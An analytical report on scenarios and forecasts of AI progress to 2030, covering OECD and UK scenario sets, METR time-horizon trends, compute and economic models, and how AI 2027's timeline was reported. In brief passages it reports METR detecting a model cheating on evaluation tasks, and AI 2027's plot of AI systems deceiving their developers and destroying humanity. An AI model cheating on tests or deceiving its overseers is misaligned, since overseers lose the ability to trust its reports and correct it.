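Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, sort the future by the pace of AI progress alone. They describe four classes of scenario and give each a historical parallel:

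| Class | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress Stalls | Much the same as in 2025 | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Progress Slows | A useful assistant for well-defined tasks of hours or days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Does many professional digital tasks that take a person a month | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer chips' power |
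| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all abilities | DNA sequencing, whose costs fell ever faster |

Simple extrapolation rules supply illustrative numbers for each class. Hobbs and colleagues also use nine OECD indicators, from language to robotics, each on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The four main scenarios assume that abilities keep improving at about their present relative speeds, and eight variants drop that assumption. In Forgetful AI, a variant of Progress Continues, systems become much more capable but still can't durably learn anything new on the job.

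Adding up the nine scores for each future is crude, because they measure different things, but it shows where the scenarios cluster and where there are gaps. The 2024 systems and Progress Stalls both total 22. The next scenarios and variants total 23, 25, 26, 28, 30 and 33, so there is little separation between the three slower classes. Simple Robots, a variant of Progress Slows, even scores higher on social interaction than Forgetful AI. No scenario or variant falls between Progress Continues at 33 and Progress Accelerates at 43. The set therefore lacks futures in which AI fully matches people at some abilities, perhaps language and problem solving, but clearly lags at others. The ministry's testers could easily spend several years testing systems that fall in that gap.

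Hobbs and colleagues say that their set of scenario classes, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, is not exhaustive. Each class assumes one pattern for the whole period, so the set leaves out futures in which the pattern changes. Their example is a future in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus.

The scenarios put the time horizon at 137 minutes in 2025. Suppose it doubled every seven months until the end of 2027, reaching about 36 hours, and then stayed there. In 2030, an official looking at the pace would say that progress had stalled. An official looking at the level would choose Progress Slows, which puts the horizon at two 24-hour days, over Progress Stalls, which puts it at four hours. Anyone who checked in 2027 would have chosen Progress Continues.

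The description of the lowest class, Progress Stalls, was already out of date for software when the OECD released the paper in February 2026. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and by GO-Science's account the horizon reached 12 hours in the month of release, three times what Progress Stalls allows for 2030. Progress could still stall at a higher level. The 2026 UK set has no equivalent class, because its lowest capability score already assumes substantial gains.

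### What reached other readers

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit and draws on over 100 experts. In the foreword to the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, says the team used scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to help policymakers see the range of possible outcomes.

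In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues reduce the OECD's four classes to three plausible outcomes. Progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. They keep brief causes for some outcomes, such as a shortage of data or energy for the slow one, but leave out the warning that the list is incomplete and the possibility that the pace changes partway through. They call the pace hard to predict and give no odds, though they add that current trends are consistent with continued improvement.

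Other organisations then summarised the summary. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources repeats the short version in *International AI safety report 2026*. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins uses the longer version, a numbered list of four plausible scenarios that it credits to the OECD. Just before the list, it reports that the complexity of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. A careful reader could work out that this trend, if it continues, leads to the third scenario. But a numbered list of four scenarios looks complete, which is the impression Hobbs and colleagues had tried to prevent.

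These documents also rely on many of the same people. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, including Bengio and six senior advisers to the Safety Report. GO-Science thanks Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, among the outside experts who helped with the 2026 UK set. The three UK trajectories closely follow the OECD's three faster classes. In the middle case, for example, both describe systems that take high-level direction from people and work autonomously within those bounds. Similar futures in all three documents are therefore not three independent opinions.

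### Stories with two endings

*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is structured more like a tree. Each of its five scenarios has a main story followed by two alternative endings, which makes ten end states. In Plateau, a "data wall" holds AI back in 2026 and models still fail at basic reasoning. American investment stalls, Europe builds on openly available models, and by 2027 the leading edge has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally.

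Because the think tank's scenario has dates, a planner can check it before 2030. American investment did not stall when the scenario had it stalling. GO-Science reports that capital spending by the major listed technology companies grew by more than 70% in a year. The think tank was asking "what if", so this isn't an error on its part, but a planner can conclude that this particular path is ruled out or at least delayed. The UK and OECD scenarios mostly describe 2030 itself, so they allow fewer such checks.

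The Centre for Future Generations also tracks the same quantities in all of its scenarios, including compute availability and competition between organisations, so even the most branch-like set has underlying continuous scales.

The official sets compare as follows.

| Set | Axes | Futures | Exclusive? | Exhaustive? | Probabilities | Works as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GO-Science, 2023 scenarios | Five, with two extremes each | 5, chosen from 32 | Elements mix | No | None | Frame made from a grid |
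| GO-Science, 2026 scenarios | Six, scored from 1 to 5 | 5 | Elements mix | No | None | Frame |
| GO-Science, 2026 trajectories | Pace of AI capability | 3 | Yes, at a single date | Yes as rates, no as levels | None | Grid |
| Hobbs and colleagues, classes | Pace of AI capability | 4, with 8 variants | Only if the pace follows one pattern | No | None | Mixture |

### Why the makers give no odds

GO-Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 report. It says that scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty, which more data or calculated probabilities cannot resolve. Hobbs and colleagues say only that it is difficult to forecast accurately or assign likelihoods. The experts they consulted disagreed with one another and had little confidence in their own predictions.

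GO-Science uses data in its scenario work, contrary to the claim that data can't help. It tells departments to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they are moving towards. New evidence also changed GO-Science's own scenarios. In 2023, the low end of the capability axis had systems that only answer requests, but by 2026 AI agents had made that end obsolete. The team now judged AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively, though it gave no numerical probability, and replaced the scenario "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn".

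Similar judgements are scattered through both documents. GO-Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, but in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at that level. Together, these imply that the team thinks Open Frontier is less likely than a future with a concentrated market.

Hobbs and colleagues asked their experts what they expected in 2030, and the answers matched the two middle scenarios, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Some of the experts also considered a stall, acceleration or even superintelligence (AI well beyond the most capable people) plausible. This informal ranking appears near the end of the paper. The executive summary says only that the evidence can't rule out any of the scenarios and that the experts agreed. There were too few interviews to support percentages, but a planner would want to know which scenarios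 the experts expected.

There is a better reason for the UK team to withhold probabilities. Its scenarios leave out any new UK government policy so that departments can test policies against them. GO-Science said in the first set that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. A probability for Transformation Economy would therefore be the chance of mass job losses if the government introduced no new policy, and newspapers would probably report it without that condition.

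Leaving out the odds can also mislead readers, a problem climate scientists argued over long before. A reader who treats the five UK scenarios as equally likely will give slow progress a 40% chance, continued progress 40% and take-off 20%, but those figures only reflect how many scenarios the team wrote for each trajectory.

### What departments do with the sets

GO-Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios to stress-test policies and that there is regular demand for them. Thirteen government bodies joined the workshops for the 2026 set. Both facts suggest interest, but they come from GO-Science itself and don't show that the scenarios changed any decisions.

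The one worked example is from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department assumed high AI capability because it saw the question for health as how the UK would deploy and govern advanced AI. It therefore dropped the two slow scenarios and extended the other three, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, further into the future. Then it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to check and refine them. The published account ends with the refined scenarios and mentions no policy changes by the department.

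By dropping the slow trajectory, the department in effect made the judgement of likelihood that GO-Science had declined to make. The two scenarios it dropped are also the ones in which public attitudes keep AI out of parts of healthcare, and the three it kept score 4, 5 and 4 on adoption. The department kept adoption as a separate uncertainty, so it may have written a low-adoption case back in. Each of the five scenarios came with a set level of adoption. Had the department started from the six scales instead, it could have fixed capability at a high score and varied adoption from 1 to 5.

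## How does a continuous trend become "slow" or "accelerated" progress?

The UK and OECD sets both sort AI capability by its speed. A speed is a number, so anyone who calls progress slow or accelerated has picked a value on a scale, whether or not they wrote it down. For the time horizon, the formula is short:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Once a forecaster has measured *H*₀, only *d* is left to choose.

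### Three doubling times

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 64 months before December 2030. In an annex to their OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues put the model's time horizon on software tasks at 26 minutes for an 80% success rate.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 64 months | Horizon in December 2030 | As working time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 4.6 | 10 hours | Just over a day |
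| 7 months | 9.1 | 245 hours | A month and a half |
| 4 months | 16 | 28,400 hours | 14 years |

The testing ministry could label these rows slow, continued and accelerated progress, though the last row shows faster progress rather than acceleration, because the doubling time stays constant within each row. Values between the rows are also possible. A five-month doubling time gives about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of work, and a team that had prepared only for a month and a half of work and for 14 years of work would have no plan for it.

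The steps between labels are less even than they look, because the same change in the doubling time *d* matters far more when *d* is short. Cutting *d* from 14 months to 13 raises the 2030 horizon by about a quarter, while cutting it from five months to four raises the horizon ninefold.

The success rate also has to stay fixed. At 50% success, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes according to METR, about five times as long as at 80%. With a seven-month doubling time, a fivefold gap is worth 17 months of progress. (Hobbs and colleagues give the 50% figure as 217 minutes in their text and 137 in a table. The 137 is right, and the 217 is probably "2 h 17" with the units lost.)

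### The OECD's four rules

Each of the four OECD classes has a rule for the doubling time, though trend lines were only one of several inputs. In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. Progress Continues keeps the doubling time at seven months, and in Progress Accelerates each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

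One extra number covers all of this. Call it *k*, the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. The first doubling takes *d* months, the next *kd*, the one after that *k*²*d*, so the first *n* doublings together take

*t* = *d* × (*k*ⁿ − 1) / (*k* − 1)

Slows has *k* = 1.3 and Accelerates has *k* = 0.9. Continues has *k* = 1, where the formula reduces to *t* = *nd*. Even Stalls fits if *k* is infinite, because then one doubling happens and the next never comes. Applied to GPT-5's 26 minutes, the rules give:

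| OECD class | *k* | August 2026 | August 2027 | August 2028 | December 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress Stalls | Infinite | 52 minutes | 52 minutes | 52 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Progress Slows | 1.3 | 78 minutes | 2.8 hours | 5.1 hours | 14 hours |
| Progress Continues | 1 | 85 minutes | 4.7 hours | 15 hours | 245 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 0.9 | 90 minutes | 6.9 hours | 50 hours | 4.5 million hours |

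The last cell is absurd, and Hobbs and colleagues don't plot it. They stop their chart at a horizon of one month because they think the measure is no longer useful beyond that. Their month is a calendar month of 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is more than four months of full-time work. At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon takes about 15 months to grow from a working month to a calendar month, so a reader who mistakes their line for a working month will date reaching a working-month horizon more than a year late.

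The four values of *k* are points on a continuous scale, and nothing distinguishes them from the values in between. If each doubling took 3% less time than the last, the horizon in December 2030 would be about 640 hours. If each took 10% longer, it would be about 49 hours. Hobbs and colleagues call their own choice of a 10% reduction per doubling "relatively arbitrary". With a 30% reduction, their Accelerates scenario arrives in 2027. With 3% it arrives in 2034, and with no acceleration it still arrives by 2037.

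As the last date shows, a steady trend also reaches the "accelerated" future, seven years later. The annex doesn't specify the horizon at which the scenario counts as having arrived, but all of the dates fit an arrival after about 20 doublings, a million-fold rise. Starting from 26 minutes, that gives a horizon of about 230 working years, far past the one-month point at which Hobbs and colleagues stop trusting the measure. The dates are best read as showing how much the timing depends on *k*.

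### Five per cent ahead after a year

Progress Accelerates has an odd property. Its doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7, and so on, and these lengths add up to a finite total. With *k* = 0.9, the formula becomes

*t* = 10*d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and *t* approaches 10*d*, which is 70 months. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into the period up to June 2031. No real quantity can do that, so the rule has to break before then. Solving for the horizon gives *H* = *H*₀ / (1 − *t*/10*d*)^6.6.

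The early part of the curve matters most to a planner who wants a warning. After 12 months it has completed 1.78 doublings, against 1.71 for the constant trend, which puts it 5% ahead. It is ahead by a factor of 1.5 after two years, 3.3 after three, and 17 after four. Progress Slows separates from the constant trend a little sooner, falling 9% behind after one year and 40% behind after two.

These measurements are too imprecise to show a 5% gap. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's published data file, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 170 minutes, a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. If the ministry relied on a single model's score, it would need roughly three years to tell Accelerates from Continues, and by then the faster curve would be at 50 hours.

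The doubling time is a better way to detect acceleration than the horizon. On the accelerating curve, the time to the next doubling shrinks by about a tenth of a month each month, from 7 months at the start to 5.8 after a year and 4.6 after two. A forecaster who fits a line through many models can estimate the doubling time to within about 20%, which might just distinguish 4.6 months from 7 but not 5.8 from 7. Detecting the acceleration therefore takes closer to two years than one.

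METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. If each doubling since 2019 had taken 10% less time than the last, starting from seven months, the curve would have reached infinity by the end of 2024. METR's data rule that out, but they can't rule out a shortening that began in 2024 or 2025.

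### Where the trend has gone since

The starting value of seven months already looks too slow. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to Metavert, METR's current fit for models released after 2023 gives 129 days, or a little over four months, with an interval from 104 to 158 days. Across that interval alone, extending the trend from GPT-5's time horizon of 26 minutes to December 2030 gives anything from one working year to 94 working years.

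A rough estimate from two data points gives an even faster pace. Metavert puts the 50% success time horizon at about 4 minutes for the best models of early 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Counting from March 2024, the horizon rose 180-fold in 23 months. That is 7.5 doublings, or one about every three months.

But Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 had reached 4 minutes when it came out in March 2023. Measuring from that release adds a year in which the record barely moved, and the doubling time becomes 4.7 months. The endpoint is also uncertain, because the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to about 60 hours. That uncertainty alone could move the three-month estimate to anywhere between 2.3 and 3.6 months.

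Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how this affected a real forecast. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR had measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. Going from 5 hours to 40 by December 2026 requires a doubling time *d* of about 4.3 months, slightly longer than in METR's current fit. The forecast had therefore implicitly placed the recent pace near the 80th percentile.

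The OECD's curves also fell behind actual progress. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and METR measured an early version's time horizon at 3.1 hours for 80% success. The Accelerates curve is at 58 minutes for that month and doesn't reach 3 hours until early 2027. Even the low end of the interval for Mythos, 1.6 hours, is above the curve. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks by then, which may have raised scores somewhat. Lee gives GPT-5 about 3 hours at 50% success, for example, compared with the older figure of 2 hours 17 minutes. But the change in tasks probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

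Whether an official should say that progress has accelerated depends on the baseline, which they may have fixed in 2025. Progress has accelerated relative to a doubling time of seven months, but the same models are on trend relative to the doubling time of about four months that METR now finds.

A trend can also speed up without the accelerating rule. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A single doubling in speed halves *d* and leaves *k* at 1, so the horizon grows faster permanently but never becomes infinite. For the first year or two, an official watching the horizon couldn't easily tell such a jump from the start of a longer acceleration.

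### How much the horizon can bear

METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Its 137-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every task of that length. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster.

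The formula treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted a curve relating how long a task takes humans to how difficult it is for AI, requiring only that longer tasks never be easier. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

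This could make the recent trend look faster than it is, because models passed through the flat stretch in 2024, but it doesn't seem to account for much of the trend. OpenAI's o1 was already past that stretch in December 2024, with a horizon of 40 minutes by Lee's figures. The horizon reached 12 hours in February 2026, which is 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth either. But GPT-5's 26 minutes, the starting point for the calculations above, falls just inside the flat stretch, so we can't infer much about the model from a few minutes' difference there.

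At the other end, METR has too few long tasks. Only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had used estimates for the others. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to all the human times, saying they come from a small and biased sample of METR's own peers. A constant bias in those times would not change the doubling time, but a bias that grew with task length would, and METR can't rule that out when most of its times for the longest tasks are estimates.

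Cheating has become the most serious problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if attempts that involve cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR excludes them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The gap between the lowest and the highest is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

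The trends above are for software, but Hobbs and colleagues also collected METR's estimates for other skills, with doubling times ranging from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for self-driving cars. The horizon for operating a computer by sight doubled every four months, starting from under two minutes. If each skill kept its own pace for 64 months, the software horizon would grow 565-fold and the driving horizon only ninefold. "Progress Continues" would then cover seven trends that all continue but steadily diverge. Naam reports that inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon for real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

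### Compute times algorithms

Forecasters who distrust horizons often start instead from inputs to AI, such as compute and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed score at predicting the next word in a text halved about every eight months, so better algorithms multiplied the effectiveness of each unit of compute by 2.8 a year.

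Growth in effective compute is growth in training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose training compute keeps growing fourfold a year and the true algorithmic gain is between twofold and sixfold.

| Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Combined, per year | After five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4× | 2× | 8× | 33,000× |
| 4× | 2.8× | 11× | 185,000× |
| 4× | 6× | 24× | 8 million× |
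| 2× | 5.7× | 11× | 185,000× |

The top and third rows differ 243-fold in effective compute, entirely because of a threefold disagreement about one input, compounded five times (3⁵ = 243). This does not imply a 243-fold gap in ability. When effective compute was growing about 11-fold a year and the horizon 3.3-fold, the horizon grew roughly as the square root of effective compute. If that relation held, the gap in task length in 2030 would be about 15-fold, but the horizon's faster growth since 2024 gives some reason to doubt the relation.

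The bottom row shows exactly the same overall progress as the second, but compute growth has halved, perhaps for lack of electricity, and better algorithms have made up for it. A planner who only asks whether progress "continued" would group the two together. The ministry has reason to separate them, because it can see data centres being built but has no comparable way to see a company's algorithms improve.

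Fourfold growth in training compute is also expensive. The cost of the compute for a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by 172, turning a $100 million run into a $17 billion one. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that the growth in compute can last until about 2030, when a single training run might draw 6 gigawatts, against roughly 20 for all the data centres in the United States today. They also expect a slowdown sooner. Compute for training models to reason had been growing about tenfold a year, and around 2026 it was due to reach the limit set by the total supply of training compute, which grows fourfold a year.

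Multiplying the rates assumes they are independent, which they may not be. Some research suggests that the most important new algorithms bring little benefit until developers apply them at large scale, which would mean that a shortage of compute slows algorithmic progress too. Other work finds that this effect would be small. If compute growth and algorithmic progress do slow together, the bottom row becomes unlikely and the low end of the range falls further.

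### Three settings of an economic model

The same construction appears in forecasts of AI's economic effects. In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues published a model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* through the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. The model has three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme change, to which the researchers attach no probabilities. Each scenario assigns values to the same seven parameters. Five describe what AI does, and the other two set how easily displaced workers can switch occupations and how quickly employers open new jobs.

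| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Settings for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks in the economy that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on tasks done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
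| **Results in 2030 (US)** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income (60% today) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Korinek and colleagues explain that the effect on GDP depends mainly on the product of the first three settings. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, each of these rises by a factor of 2.5 to 3 (for the productivity gain, the model uses the logarithm, which goes from 0.30 to 0.80). Their product rises 20-fold, and so does the gain in GDP. Getting from the first column to the last therefore requires raising all three settings together, but no extreme assumption about any one of them.

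Moving these factors in different directions produces futures that none of the named scenarios covers. In Showroom, one of the boxes in the ministry's grid, models are very strong but few firms deploy them. Multiplying the extreme values for what AI can affect and how much it helps by the modest value for use gives 0.08, which implies a GDP gain of about 11% when scaled from the published results. The substantial scenario has a similar gain, but with much weaker models in much wider use. An economist might not care about the difference, but someone testing models would.

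The columns also omit the parameters that Korinek and colleagues held fixed. One is how readily investors supply more capital when returns rise. In the extreme scenario, a low value cuts the GDP gain from 32% to 21%, and unlimited supply raises it to 43%. The low value also changes average wages from a rise of nearly 10% to a fall of 9%. Another parameter is how slowly pay adjusts in the office and professional jobs that AI affects. In the extreme scenario, unemployment among those workers is under 3% with fully flexible pay and 24% with very rigid pay.

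All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. On the model's growth paths, AI would be doing about 2%, 3% or 4.5% of all tasks by mid-2027 in the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, and 4%, 12% or 30% in 2030. Anton Korinek told Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two will show how fast capability, use and productivity are rising. He may be right about the inputs, but distinguishing 2% of tasks from 3% would require better statistics than now exist. The usual surveys count firms that use AI at all, and Korinek and colleagues warn that such counts overstate how many tasks firms do with it.

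The model leaves out robots, recessions, policy responses and catastrophes. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the model's reviewers thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

Korinek and colleagues also used a public survey to set the model's parameters. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was a GDP gain of 8.6% and unemployment of 4.6%, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

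The answers behind that result, however, differ considerably from the substantial scenario's assumptions, even though the totals are similar. The median respondent expected AI to be able to affect 44% of tasks, which is nearer the extreme scenario, and to work alone about half the time, as in the modest one. They also expected displaced workers to need about eight months to find new work, longer than the substantial scenario assumes. Only 3,259 people, about 30% of the sample, answered all five questions, so the results describe the minority who had a view on every question.

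Their views also varied widely. The middle half of respondents gave answers that implied GDP gains of 3% to 19%, and Anthropic counts about 10% of all respondents as in line with the extreme scenario. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

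## How are forecasts of when advanced AI arrives shown to decision makers?

Forecasters can use a trend to estimate how capable AI will be by a given date, as the testing ministry's forecaster did when estimating the time horizon at the end of 2030. They can also use the same arithmetic to estimate when AI will reach a given capability, which is how they forecast the arrival of advanced AI. The resulting date is much easier to repeat than a horizon of 10,000 hours, and people tend to repeat it without mentioning the uncertainty.

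### One forecast in four forms

Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster estimated, for each year, the chance that AI able to do all of a company's programming would first appear that year. The numbers are invented.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 14% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 10% | 43% |
| 2030 | 8% | 51% |
| 2031–2035 | 26% | 77% |
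| 2036–2045 | 13% | 90% |
| After 2045 | 10% | 100% |

A forecaster asked by a minister for a single year could fairly give at least three answers from the table. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, though there is an 86% chance that advanced AI does not arrive that year. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total of the probabilities passes 50%. The average is about 2034, if arrivals after 2045 come in 2060 on average.

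The mode comes before the median because the distribution is skewed to the right. Advanced AI can't arrive before the forecast is made, but it could arrive decades after the most likely year, so a lot of probability is spread thinly over the late years. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, adds in a reply to a reader that compute and the number of human researchers grow more slowly the further ahead one projects, which stretches the late end of the distribution.

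Unlike the median, the mode also depends on how the forecaster groups the years. If the forecaster sorted the same table into pairs of years, 2026–27 would have 20% and 2028–29 would have 23%, so the most likely period would no longer include the most likely year.

The forecaster could instead give a median with a range, such as 2030 with an 80% range from 2027 to 2045, or show the minister the last column as a curve. The curve is the most useful form for someone with a deadline. If the ministry's new testing centre opens at the end of 2028, there is a one in three chance that the AI it was meant to test arrives first. An official who had heard only "2030" would think the centre would open in time.

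The fourth form is a dated story. The writer picks one path through the table, usually near the mode, and describes what happens month by month.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

The best-known AI scenario that assigns dates to events is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded the finished draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

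*Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's five authors, summarises the plot. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries race.

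AI 2027 splits into two endings in the third quarter of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, explained to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that OpenBrain has by then handed its research over to AI systems, and some of its staff find signs that these systems are deceiving them. The company can choose an easy fix or a thorough one. In the "race" ending, AI goes on to destroy humanity. Kokotajlo and his coauthors wrote the "slowdown" ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome as well, starting from roughly the same premises.

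The scenario's two branches split over a decision but follow the same timeline. In both, a company has automated AI research by the autumn of 2027. A reader who sees two endings may assume they reflect uncertainty about timing, but the story uses a single date and leaves out the uncertainty about it.

That uncertainty was large. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for the explosion in AI capability moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one in five chance that things go at least that fast. 2027 is in the same position in the invented table. According to *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a forum post, almost nobody associated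 with the project seemed to expect the pace it depicts.

In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to its website explaining that its authors don't know when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

### What readers made of the title

The New York Times ran Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". But near the start of the interview, Kokotajlo says that the 2027 story was one scenario and a best guess, and that he would now put the date closer to 2028.

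The bigger confusion came in January 2026, after the team published a new forecasting model. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, and other outlets repeated the story. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opens by saying that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian version, does mention that 2027 was only a most likely date, then compares it with the early 2030s for autonomous programming and gives 2034 for superintelligence. The oddest reading is in an Argentine article, Ekko Noticias' *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad*, which claims that Kokotajlo predicted the world would end in April 2027, although people survive for years after that even in the race ending.

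*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several newspapers compared an old mode with a new median. Some also credited Kokotajlo with the dates that the model's website showed by default, which came from his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. The forecasters accept part of the blame because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. They wrote to each publication, and the only one that answered denied any error.

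The change is smaller when each forecaster's median for AGI is compared with his own earlier median. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of roughly two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, a delay of roughly three and a half. Comparing the title of AI 2027 with the reported 2034 suggests a delay of seven years.

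It is hard to tell how officials read *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US vice president JD Vance read it, and Antena 3 says he seemed to refer to it in a May 2025 interview about the AI race with China. Neither account shows which date he took from it. He seems to have taken the idea of a race from it, which is part of the plot and doesn't depend much on the year.

### The model behind the later dates

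AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the two simpler models the group had published alongside the story. It works in three stages. The first extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the time horizon at which the user thinks AI could replace all of a company's programmers, a milestone the group calls Automated Coder. The model bends the trend down if growth in compute or staff slows, and up as AI speeds up research. The second stage estimates how long AI then needs to match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. The third models AI improving itself without human help.

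Most of the model's settings are guesses, so it runs many times with values drawn from each forecaster's ranges, and the spread of results becomes the forecast. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Lifland put the 10th percentile for Automated Coder at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The 10th percentile is five years before the median, and the 90th is more than fifty years after it.

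With all settings at their middle values, the old model forecast a slightly more demanding programming milestone for January 2027, and the new one forecast it for December 2031. The group attributes about two of those five years to a smaller boost from AI before full automation, and about a year each to revised settings, slower growth in compute and staff, and the compute that experiments need. Nearly all of the shift came from changing the model, and very little from AI developments in 2025. A planner who sees only the published date can't tell whether it moved because the model changed or because of developments in AI.

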